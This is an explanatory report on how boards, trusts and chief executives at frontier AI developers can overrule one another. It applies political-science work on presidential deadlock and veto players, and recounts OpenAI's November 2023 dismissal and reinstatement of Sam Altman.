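# Deadlock between boards and chief executives at frontier AI developers

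## Who can overrule the chief executive of an AI developer?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX, the rocket company that bought Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026. Each is led by its own chief executive or its parent company's. Some also have a second body meant to put safety, or a wider public mission, ahead of profit. This report calls any such body a "safety board", whether it is a nonprofit's board, a committee of directors or a trust.

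The chief executive and the safety board may disagree, for instance over whether a new model is safe enough to release. Either can end the dispute if it has the power to dismiss the other, but the dispute may never be resolved if neither has that power and each can block what the other wants. Which situation a developer is in depends mostly on company law, whose default design makes a lasting stalemate unlikely.

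### The ordinary chain of command

Stockholders own an ordinary company and vote on its biggest decisions. They also elect its board of directors, usually once a year. Officers, including the chief executive, run the business from day to day. One person can be both a director and an officer, as Sam Altman of OpenAI was in November 2023.

The board appoints the officers and can dismiss them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) examines startups funded by venture capital firms. These investors insist on board seats to reduce their risk, and control of the board gives them influence over budgets, pay, long-term strategy, and the hiring and firing of senior managers.

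Supervision has a practical limit, though. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a board that oversees the main risks and managers who are directly responsible for assessing and controlling them. Most large companies divide the work in roughly this way, so directors usually learn about a danger from the same officers whose judgment they have to check.

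Directors and officers also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and in someone else's interest instead of their own, normally that of the company and its stockholders. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, the norm is that financial returns to stockholders should prevail when safety and profit conflict. The paper adds that managers have more room than this suggests. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on proper information, so a board can usually defend a cautious decision.

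Delaware boards must keep systems to monitor the risks most critical to the business, and a board that does not try to do so breaches its duty of loyalty. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, applies that rule to AI companies and notes that the law requires directors to pay attention but does not specify what they should conclude. A board could study a dangerous model closely, release it anyway and still satisfy the duty to monitor.

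None of this tends to produce stalemate, because the chief executive answers to the board and the board answers to the stockholders. A majority of the directors can remove a chief executive who defies the board. If the directors defy the stockholders, the stockholders can replace them at the next election or sooner. A stockholder with most of the votes can therefore change the chief executive by electing directors who will appoint a new one.

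The chief executive of an ordinary company is in much the same position as a prime minister, who stays in office only while a majority of parliament will tolerate it. By contrast, a legislature can reject a fixed-term president's bills for years but cannot remove the president except by impeachment. The analogy is imperfect, since stockholders are not citizens and can sell their shares and leave, but the relevant similarity is that one side can remove the other at will.

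A founder with most of the shareholder votes chooses the directors who could dismiss the founder. Many technology companies have two classes of voting stock. According to Fortune (2026), founders and insiders typically get 10 or even 20 votes a share while everybody else gets one, and Meta and Google's parent Alphabet both use this arrangement. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large investors, considers "one share, one vote" a bedrock principle. CII (2026) told SpaceX in a letter that a single class of voting stock keeps a board accountable to all stockholders. Outside investors may dislike founder control, but it is close to the opposite of deadlock because one person can settle every dispute.

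### Forms that put a mission beside profit

OpenAI and Anthropic altered the standard corporate design because they were concerned that pursuing only profit would lead to unsafe choices. The mildest alteration is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes this duty from Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic's chosen benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." OpenAI's operating company became a PBC in October 2025. xAI was a PBC for about a year before it became a standard corporation again.

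The balancing duty does not rank the three interests. Directors who delay a lucrative product on safety grounds have a good legal defense if a stockholder objects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. But directors who release the product can also claim to have balanced the interests. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the public benefit corporation form achieves little on its own, because a company can satisfy its requirements while using the public interest as a pretext. Unless the charter provides otherwise, stockholders still elect the directors, and the directors still choose the chief executive.

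A nonprofit parent changes who holds power. A nonprofit has no stockholders and may not distribute profits to private individuals, and its board typically chooses its own successors. It cannot sell shares, a serious handicap in a business that needs so much capital, but it can control a for-profit company that does. OpenAI adopted this structure after donations fell short. Today the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC while holding only about 26% of it, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, so the Foundation's control cannot come from the size of its stake. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 sat on the nonprofit's board and, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes, had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders.

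Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees hold property for a stated aim rather than for particular people. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose only important right is to elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out the original plan, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors, then two, then three. They now have the right to choose a majority. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the design insulates trustees from any financial interest in the company so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'.

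It is not obvious who can hold the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trustees to account. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, define accountability to investors as the investors' power to replace a person. By that definition, OpenAI's nonprofit directors are not accountable to investors, and Anthropic's trustees are only slightly accountable, because a large majority of stockholders can dismiss them. Fried and Reiter call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the only other company they have found that gave such guardians the power to override investors in a sharp conflict.

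McDonnell and Rozenshtein offer a more hopeful comparison with Denmark, where foundations own many commercial companies. These foundations have self-perpetuating boards and no stockholders above them, and most studies find that their companies perform about as well as ordinary ones. It is unclear how much this should reassure an AI developer. Fried and Reiter think the mission at Novo Nordisk, a drug company controlled by a Danish foundation, fits well with what investors want, whereas a safety board is useful when the two diverge.

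### Separate tenures, and what counts as deadlock

Trusts and nonprofit parents can split the single line of authority in two. The split is complete when neither the safety board nor the chief executive can appoint or remove the other, an arrangement this report calls separate tenures. Separate tenures alone do not cause deadlock. For example, a chief executive who could not remove the members of an advisory panel could still ignore the panel if it had no power to block decisions.

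A board and a chief executive are deadlocked when each can block the other's safety policy but neither can impose its own or remove the other. A board that can block a release and also replace the chief executive is not deadlocked, however long the dispute lasts, because it has a way to end it.

Company lawyers often use "deadlock" more narrowly, to mean a tied vote, as when a board of six splits three to three and no motion passes. Because everyone in the dispute sits on the same board, a simple rule can settle it, such as an odd number of seats or a casting vote for the chair.

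A rule for breaking tied votes does not help when two bodies can veto each other, because each body may be unanimous. Ben & Jerry's came close to this after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. Independent directors, who chose their own successors, had authority over the brand's social mission and integrity, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. Adding a director would only have enlarged an existing majority. A mutual veto is the only situation commonly called deadlock that can meet the definition, and it does so only if neither body can remove the other.

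OpenAI's board had full legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and used it, although the crisis is often treated as an example of deadlock. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fan and Nguyen, and Altman returned within five days. The directors lacked the means to keep the company running after the vote, and more formal authority would not have given them those means.

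A board may also never use its power. Fried and Reiter report the standard criticism of mission guardians, that they will do too little because the company must keep raising money and must placate founders and employees who own stock. To an outsider, a captive board looks the same as a satisfied one, because if every proposal that reached the directors was safe, they had nothing to refuse. Public calm does not prove agreement either, since Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their conflicts privately for about two decades before the arrangement broke down in 2021.

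### Who appoints and removes whom

The table shows who can overrule the chief executive at five developers as of late 2026. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it gives only the general form of control.

| Developer | Safety board and who appoints it | Who can remove the safety board | Who appoints the chief executive | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee; the OpenAI Foundation's board appoints it | The Foundation's board, which chooses its own successors | The board of OpenAI Group, which the Foundation controls | The same board |
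| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust; the trustees choose their own successors | A large majority of stockholders can change or end the trust | Anthropic's board; the trust can elect a majority of it | The same board; the trust cannot do so directly |
| Google DeepMind | No trust or nonprofit above the company | Not applicable | Alphabet, its owner | Alphabet |
| Meta | No trust or nonprofit above the company | Not applicable | Meta's board, which stockholders elect with unequal votes | Meta's board |
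| SpaceX's AI division | None, and no safety committee in SpaceX's June 2026 filing | Not applicable | SpaceX's board; Musk heads the whole company | Holders of most Class B votes, which means Musk |

Unlike the other developers, SpaceX has a charter that denies the board the power to remove the chief executive. Only a majority vote of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Musk. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) put his voting power at 85% shortly before the company went public. In *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, three public pension officials, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, projected about 79% and called the arrangement more restrictive than those at Meta and Alphabet. SpaceX cannot have a deadlock in the sense defined above, because no second body has the power to overrule Musk.

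At OpenAI, the Foundation has authority over both the committee and the company. Its board could legally settle a dispute in favour of either, so the two sides' tenures are not fully separate.

Nasdaq's rules class both Anthropic and SpaceX as "controlled companies", listed companies in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX's controlling party is its chief executive, while Anthropic's, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, is the trust. But Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Chief Executive Dario Amodei, together hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, which include the election of the remaining directors.

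The trustees do not owe their positions to Amodei, but only the board can remove him. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President". Trustees who wanted him gone would have to persuade a majority of directors, or replace the directors they control with people who would vote to remove him. On paper they can do this, but it takes two steps where an ordinary board needs one, and the directors could refuse because they owe their duty to the company and its three-way balance.

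## How do separate tenures lead to deadlock?

Every presidential democracy has separate tenures, because voters choose the president and the legislature in separate votes and neither can normally dismiss the other. Political scientists therefore have a long record of what happens when the two disagree. The best-known warning about this arrangement is Juan Linz's 1990 essay "The Perils of Presidentialism." Part of its argument about democracies also applies to any two bodies that share power without owing their positions to each other.

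### Linz's argument

Linz began by observing that few stable democracies have presidential systems. *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy* (Mainwaring and Shugart, 1993) summarizes his explanation before criticizing it. A president and a legislature both win office by popular vote, so each can claim to speak for the people. If most legislators want one policy and the president wants another, both claims are sound. Linz wrote that "no democratic principle exists to resolve disputes between the executive and the legislature" about which of them represents the popular will.

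Fixed terms prolong such a dispute because a legislature cannot vote out a president the way a parliament can vote out a prime minister. *The Virtues of Parliamentarism* (Linz, 1990), a reply to critics, gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, whom a parliamentary majority could unseat without a constitutional crisis. In a pure presidential system, the president also cannot dissolve the legislature and ask voters for a friendlier one.

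Linz also thought that presidents have weak reasons to compromise. One person wins the whole executive branch, and the losers wait four or five years without any share in it. Most constitutions bar presidents from serving successive terms, so they rush. Linz blamed this for badly designed policies and needless anger at the opposition.

The last step leads from stalemate to collapse. According to the summary in *Democratic Institutions and Regime Survival* (Cheibub and Limongi, 2002), the constitution provides no way to settle the conflict, so the two sides look for one outside it, and the democracy may collapse.

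Linz therefore claimed both that separate tenures produce deadlock and that deadlock destroys democracies. Only the first claim matters much for AI developers, but most of the research has tested the second.

### What happened in real democracies

The raw numbers support Linz's argument. Mainwaring and Shugart list 31 countries that by 1992 had been continuously democratic for at least 25 years. Of these, 24 were parliamentary and four were presidential: Colombia, Costa Rica, the United States and Venezuela. Of 50 democratic breakdowns since 1945, 27 happened in presidential systems and 19 in parliamentary ones.

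But nearly all the presidential systems were in poorer countries, where democracy of any kind is fragile. Among less developed countries, five parliamentary democracies and three presidential ones had lasted the 25 years, too small a difference to prove anything. Mainwaring and Shugart still largely agreed with Linz, but they added that much depends on the kind of presidential system. They thought presidential systems worked better when presidents had weak powers over legislation.

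Scott Mainwaring emphasized the number of political parties. In a two-party system, the president's party often holds a majority in the legislature or comes close. When there are many parties, it may hold only a small minority of seats, and allies can desert the president without bringing down the government. Mainwaring's study of Brazil, *Dilemmas of Multiparty Presidential Democracy*, describes presidents who almost never had a majority and easily came into conflict with the legislature.

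Later research has weakened this view. *The Surprising Success of Multiparty Presidentialism* (2012) reports that multiparty presidential systems had become the most common form of presidential democracy and worked rather well. Mainwaring came to largely agree. In an article extracted by New America (2023), he and Lee Drutman write that presidents build coalitions in many ways and often get their programs passed. Two sides with separate tenures can evidently bargain, provided each has something the other wants.

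José Antonio Cheibub made the most systematic attack on Linz's theory in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), which examined every democracy that existed between 1946 and 2002. The yearly chance of becoming a dictatorship was about 1.7% for a parliamentary democracy and 4.2% for a presidential one, which implies expected lives of 58 and 24 years. Cheibub attributed this gap to the tendency of presidential systems to follow military dictatorships, and argued that democracies with a military past are fragile whether or not they have a president.

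To test this, Cheibub estimated the chance that a democracy would collapse in a given year. His model included whether the country had a president, its income per head, whether it was in Latin America and whether its previous dictatorship had been military. A previous military dictatorship sharply raised the risk of collapse. Once the model took that into account, having a president made no detectable difference.

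The finding is disputed. Cheibub and Limongi had reported five years earlier that presidential democracies died sooner even when the type of previous dictatorship was the same. Terry's unpublished draft, *Measuring the Presidential Risk Factor* (2008), reanalyzed Cheibub's data and found that presidents did raise the risk in democracies born before the Cold War ended, though not in later ones. Sing studied 85 countries in *Explaining democratic survival globally (1946-2002)* and agreed with Cheibub that presidential systems are not intrinsically more fragile, but found that a military past does not explain their breakdowns either. Cheibub had admitted that his theory still needed testing as thorough as Linz's had received. Nobody has shown convincingly that separate tenures by themselves bring democracies down.

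Deadlock was fairly common in presidential democracies between 1946 and 1996. Cheibub and Limongi counted a country as deadlocked when the president was likely to veto a bill that most legislators supported and the majority was too small to override the veto. These conditions held in about a third of the years that these democracies existed. In a typical year, one in 26 of the deadlocked democracies became a dictatorship, compared with one in 31 of the others. Cheibub and Limongi think this difference is too small to justify the usual alarm about deadlock. However, their measure is based on seat counts and veto rules, so it identifies years when deadlock could occur rather than counting the bills that actually died.

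### Two vetoes on one scale

Linz's theory does not predict which disputes will end in deadlock. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a more exact tool in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), which defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Each veto player has an ideal policy and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The options that every veto player prefers to the existing policy form the winset. If the winset is empty, the policy cannot change.

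Tsebelis was writing about governments, but this example applies the same reasoning to an AI developer, using invented numbers. Suppose the strictness of a developer's safeguards runs from 0 (no safeguards) to 10 (it releases nothing). The chief executive wants 3 and the safety board wants 7. Both must agree to any change, and neither can remove the other.

If the existing policy is 5, it stays in place because the chief executive rejects anything stricter and the board rejects anything looser. The same is true of every policy from 3 to 7, inclusive, so one side may be entirely content with a policy that the other cannot change.

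Now suppose that the existing policy is 1, which both sides think is too lax. The chief executive's ideal is 3, and 5 is as far from that as 1 is, so the chief executive will accept nothing stricter than 5. The board would accept any increase. The two sides can therefore agree on a stricter policy, up to 5, but if they settle anywhere between 3 and 5, they will not agree to change it afterward.

The table gives the results for other starting points, assuming that one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and the other accepts if it would be no worse off.

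| Existing policy | Policies both sides would accept | Result if the chief executive makes the offer | Result if the board makes the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | Up to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Up to 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 to 7 | No change | No change | No change |
| 8 | Down to 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | Down to 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | Down to 4 | 4 | 7 |

The outcome depends as much on the existing policy as on what either side wants. The chief executive will concede more when that policy is far too lax for both sides, and will accept up to 6 if the starting point is 0, but only up to 4 if it is 2. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than existing policy, since what happens without an agreement need not be what happened before. A developer's default rule, such as no release without approval, therefore sets the starting point for bargaining.

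The right to make the offer is valuable too. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argues that legislatures in presidential systems usually have more influence over laws than presidents do, because they write the bills and the president can only accept or reject them. In a company, the chief executive's staff would normally write the safety policy and the board would approve it. In the example, if the existing policy is 1, this arrangement produces safeguards of 3, whereas a board that could draft the policy itself would have obtained 5.

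The further apart the chief executive and the board are, the wider the stuck range. If the board wanted 4 instead of 7, only policies from 3 to 4 would be stuck. Adding another veto player widens the range only if that player's preferred policy lies outside it. With the board at 7, an investor with a veto who wanted 5 would change nothing, because any move that suits both the chief executive and the board also suits the investor. Tsebelis says that the other players "absorb" such a player. An investor who wanted 2 would extend the stuck range, so that it ran from 2 to 7.

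Voting rules inside the board can also widen the range of stuck policies. Suppose the five board members want 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Under simple majority rule, the member who wants 7 decides. If four of the five must agree, a policy of 7.5 also becomes stuck, because only three members would vote to loosen it and the chief executive would block any tightening. The stuck range now runs from 3 to 8. A supermajority rule meant to protect the board's independence can therefore make agreement with the chief executive harder.

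A single scale exaggerates the problem because real disputes cover several issues, so the two sides may be able to trade concessions. Tsebelis's own diagrams use two scales. A chief executive who cares most about release dates might accept stricter testing if the board supported a large fundraising round in return. Presidents without a legislative majority build coalitions through similar trades. Such trades are harder when one side regards an issue as a matter of principle, as a safety board may well regard the risk of a catastrophe.

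### When models change and the policy does not

A policy that the board and chief executive cannot agree to change may do little harm while conditions stay the same, but as AI capabilities change, a written rule can become much less effective without anyone voting to relax it.

Suppose that a developer requires two weeks of outside testing before each release, which amounts to a strictness of 6 for its current models. The next model can work unattended for days and find flaws in other companies' software. Two weeks is too short to examine it properly, so the same rule now amounts to a strictness of only 4. This alarms the board, which wants 7. The chief executive wants 3, so the change brings the policy closer to that ideal and gives the chief executive no reason to agree to a longer test. The board therefore cannot restore even the previous level of protection.

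The deadlock may continue even if the new model worries the chief executive too. A chief executive who now wants 4 instead of 3 has moved toward the board, but the effective policy is already 4, so nothing changes. Tsebelis gives a similar example with three players, in which one shifts position and the policy still cannot change. Only a larger shift would have an effect. If the chief executive came to want 5, both sides would accept any policy up to 6.

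Replacing the board or the chief executive can end a deadlock when persuasion fails. If a new chief executive wanted 6, the board could move the policy from 4 all the way to 7. Under separate tenures, neither side can replace the other with someone more agreeable.

Tsebelis uses this reasoning to explain why governments fall when a shock arrives and the veto players are too numerous or too far apart to respond together. In France in 1984, the coalition of Socialists and Communists broke up when President François Mitterrand chose austerity to keep the country in the European Monetary System. In a parliamentary system, this deadlock usually leads to a new government. Where terms are fixed, pressure for change may lead a leader to break the rules, as President Alberto Fujimori did when he dissolved Peru's parliament.

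Cheibub would object to that last inference, because deadlock seems to have little effect on whether a democracy survives. Tsebelis relied partly on a comparison in which 6 of 15 systems with legislatively strong presidents broke down, against 4 of 17 with weak ones. With so few cases, a few different outcomes would erase the gap. The argument that a shock can leave a policy stranded follows from the two vetoes alone, so it does not depend on this evidence.

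### The advantage of lasting longer

In the example so far, each side has compared the offer with the existing policy and ignored the future. Real people also consider how long they and their opponents will stay in their posts.

The British House of Lords, for example, can delay most laws but cannot veto them. Tsebelis cites his research with Jeannette Money, which found that such upper houses defeated bills just by delaying them until an election, after which the government dropped them. A lower house that needs a law soon will make concessions to avoid the delay. The calculation below extends Tsebelis's basic framework, which leaves out this kind of impatience.

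Suppose the existing policy is again 1, and the chief executive offers the board 3 and will accept nothing higher. The board expects the chief executive to leave in a year and the successor to want 4. It also expects to make the next offer. The board's loss each year is the distance between the policy and its ideal of 7.

If the board accepts 3, it loses 4 points in the first year. The successor, who wants 4, will then go no higher than 5, which is as far from 4 as 3 is, so the board loses 2 points in every later year. If it refuses, the policy stays at 1 and the board loses 6 points in the first year. But the policy will then be three points from the successor's ideal of 4, so the successor will accept anything up to 7, and the board loses nothing in later years.

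Over two years, a board loses 6 points whether it refuses or accepts an improvement. Over three years, it loses 6 by refusing and 8 by accepting. A board that expects to serve three years or more therefore does better by refusing, while members who will leave within a year do better by accepting. Refusing benefits a chief executive just as much if they face an overly strict policy of 9 and expect to outlast the current trustees.

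So the side with the longer horizon has a reason to let a bad policy stand. A safety board in that position would have to leave weak safeguards in place for a year to get better ones later. This calculation assumes that a bad year does no lasting damage. If a dangerous release could cause permanent harm, the board may have to accept a poor deal at once, and a chief executive who knows this can refuse to offer a better one.

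It is not always obvious which side has the longer time horizon. A term-limited president has a known leaving date, but a founder who runs a company usually has none, which favors the chief executive. However, a trust whose trustees choose their own successors can in principle outlast any founder. This helps the trust only if the new trustees want what the old ones wanted, so disputes over appointing trustees may matter more than disputes over any particular model.

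### What carries over to companies

Applying these ideas to AI developers requires inference, since the research on Linz's theory is about the survival of democracies. Two of the ideas apply well to companies. A company can have independent tenure as easily as a state can, because it depends on who can appoint and remove whom. The effect of a mutual veto follows from arithmetic, so the stuck range would still be 3 to 7 if the players were two chambers of a parliament or two business partners.

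The theory applies only to the extent that a company has both features, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has tenures as separate as those of an American president and Congress.

Linz's point about rival mandates applies poorly to AI developers. Nobody elects a chief executive or a trustee to represent the public, so neither can claim a popular mandate against the other. They base their claims to authority instead on a charter, a stated mission, technical knowledge or the money they have raised. Disputes over who has the power to decide are therefore easier to settle, because a court can read the charter and rule on them. A court would be much less willing to rule on whether a model is safe. AI developers also have no equivalent of the election that normally ends a presidential deadlock, when voters replace one side or both.

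A better political comparison may be an upper house that can block laws but cannot dismiss the government. A safety board with a veto over releases but no power over the chief executive's job would be in a similar position. Mainwaring and Shugart argue that Canada, Germany and Japan have a milder version of Linz's problem, even though all three are parliamentary. These countries have been stable democracies for decades, which suggests that a blocking body can coexist with an executive it cannot remove.

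The biggest difference is that people can leave a company far more easily than a country. Staff can join a competitor within weeks and investors can refuse to fund the next round, so both groups can affect the outcome without a formal veto. Tsebelis recognizes that powerful outsiders, such as army officers, can act as veto players in some countries. An AI developer's employees may do so too, as OpenAI's did in November 2023.

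The ability of employees and investors to leave can end a deadlock quickly, because a company that is losing its researchers and its funding cannot wait for years as a government can. It helps whichever side the departing people support. Employees who own stock and want a release put pressure on the safety board by threatening to leave, while safety researchers whom the company cannot easily replace put pressure on the chief executive. Competition makes delay more harmful, because rivals can release their own models while one developer argues.

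Disputes over AI safety are also partly about facts. In the example, the chief executive and the board have fixed ideals of 3 and 7, as if they had different tastes. In practice, they may want much the same level of safety but disagree about how dangerous a model is. Good tests could then bring them closer together, though tests would rarely do this for political parties with opposed ideologies. The chief executive and the board would both have to trust the tests, and the board often depends on the chief executive's staff to run them.

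Cheibub's dispute with Linz suggests caution in comparing developers that have safety boards with those that do not, because institutions are not assigned at random. *Why Do Military Dictatorships Become Presidential Democracies?* examines 111 transitions to democracy and argues that military rulers choose systems with strong veto players to protect their own position before they give up power. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic also chose their structures, partly because they were already worried about safety. If their companies turn out to be more cautious than others, or more prone to internal conflict, the cause could be the structure or the kind of people who wanted it.

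## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, by a simple vote, so his tenure was not separate from theirs. They dismissed him on a Friday, but the dismissal failed because of people who had no vote on it. By the following Tuesday night, the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and most of them had agreed to leave.

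### Five days in November

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Chief Scientist Ilya Sutskever, and President Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were independent directors: technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. The independent directors owned no stock in the company, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal.

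That autumn Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on November 16 four of the six directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. If one of the four had sided with Altman and Brockman, the vote would have tied.

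They told Altman by video call at noon the next day. Their public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work, but it gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He quit within hours, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers were leaving too, including the director of research.

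Over the weekend, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital campaigned for Altman's return, as did OpenAI's executives. According to Fried and Reiter, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, and one director answered that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. The board also talked briefly with Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever later testified that his colleagues were more open to the merger than he was, which Toner has publicly disputed.

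By Sunday evening the talks about bringing Altman back had broken down. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits," according to *Directionally very bad*, Internal Tech Emails' collection of messages from court records. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that they stood by their decision to remove Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

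Shortly before midnight in California, Altman urged Murati to organize a petition in which everyone threatened to quit and join him. Murati then asked Nadella to confirm that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee at the same pay, and he did. By early Monday she had nearly 500 signatures, including Sutskever's, and planned to make them public unless the board resigned at once.

About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees eventually signed the letter. Other counts differ slightly, but all exceed 90% of the staff. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI," according to TRT World's *Hundreds of OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus to join ex-CEO Altman*. They said they would leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. According to Fan and Nguyen, the signatories also asked for two new independent directors and suggested names.

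The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, November 21, Pacific time. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a nonvoting observer seat on the board.

The old directors did get some concessions in return. Altman and Brockman went back to their jobs without their board seats, and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened. But Altman was back on the board by March 2024.

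### The people without a vote

The board's legal position was strong throughout. Neither the staff nor the investors could vote the directors out, so the directors could have ignored the staff letter calling for their resignation and stayed. OpenAI had also warned investors in writing that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation."

However, the letter changed what the directors could achieve by staying. They presumably wanted OpenAI to carry on under a new chief executive, but nearly all its employees had now refused to work there on those terms. Realistically, either Altman would return with the nonprofit still in charge, or he would rebuild much of the same laboratory inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no say. In Tsebelis's terms, the second outcome had become the default, and the directors probably liked it even less than Altman's return.

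This also weakens the argument that destroying the company might serve its mission. That argument makes much less sense if the research would move elsewhere instead of stopping.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed the letter for this reason. According to a news report carried by Sarkari Forms, she later told a jury that she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Sutskever similarly said he changed sides because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

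Other signatories had financial reasons. Employees owned part of OpenAI's for-profit company, and a collapse could have made their stock worthless. Microsoft promised to match their pay, which reduced what they would lose by leaving, though it is unclear whether the promise covered the value of their stock. It is impossible to tell from the signatures alone how many people were protecting their savings, how many admired Altman, and how many reasoned as Campbell did.

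Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Altman told the staff afterward that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so the threat was never tested. Murati's messages suggest that a departure might have been messy, because she worried about losing researchers to Google DeepMind and Musk as well. But the directors could not wait to find out, since a laboratory that loses even half its researchers may not recover.

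Microsoft made the threat believable. It owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion, though it had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, the main physical requirement for training large models. At the trial described below, a judge asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could have built powerful AI without a large investor. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," he replied, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

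Microsoft only had to offer OpenAI's staff another place to work. It did not have to threaten to cut OpenAI off, and in public it stayed committed to the partnership. Altman told Murati that if the petition failed, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip," meaning computing power and intellectual property. Few employers could have made such an offer to 770 people over a weekend. Without it, the employees would have been threatening to leave for different competitors or become unemployed.

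Investors such as Thrive had less direct leverage. They could lobby and refuse to invest again, but they could not give OpenAI's staff another place to work.

The board also lost control of the management it had just appointed. Murati had supplied evidence against Altman and accepted the interim post, but she was soon working for his return. She was the first to sign the letter and, as interim chief executive, apparently tried to rehire him. The directors had named her in the same document that dismissed Altman, but they had not made sure she would defend the decision.

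The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out. With the support of the staff and Microsoft, he could force out most of the directors.

### Four explanations

Some of the explanations for the crisis answer different questions, though people often treat them as rivals. A dispute about safety or honesty might explain why the directors tried to remove the chief executive, but it would not explain why they failed.

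| Explanation | What it would explain | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety dispute | Why the directors acted | Minutes or messages about a release that they wanted to stop |
| Dispute about honesty | Why the directors acted | Specific false statements by Altman, confirmed by records or by people who heard them |
| Poor preparation | Why the dismissal failed | Signs that staff and Microsoft would have accepted a dismissal that the board had explained |
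| Guardians who answer to nobody | Both, and the harm that followed | Signs that directors answerable to investors would have handled the same facts better, and that safety work declined because of the dismissal |

#### Safety or honesty?

Shear, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, denied within days that the directors had dismissed Altman over safety. Early press reports had described a struggle between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who feared the technology.

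The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

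The review warrants caution. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman. The summary gives no example of what he did to lose the directors' trust, and Tech Brew relays a finding by The New Yorker that the investigation never produced a written report. Still, the review also supported the old board in part, concluding that the board's statement of November 17 had accurately described its reasons. OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that the directors had acted in good faith.

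The directors also emphasized honesty in their own accounts. Toner said in an interview covered by Fortune (2024) that all four had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that judged Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She accused Altman of responding by lying to other directors to get her off the board.

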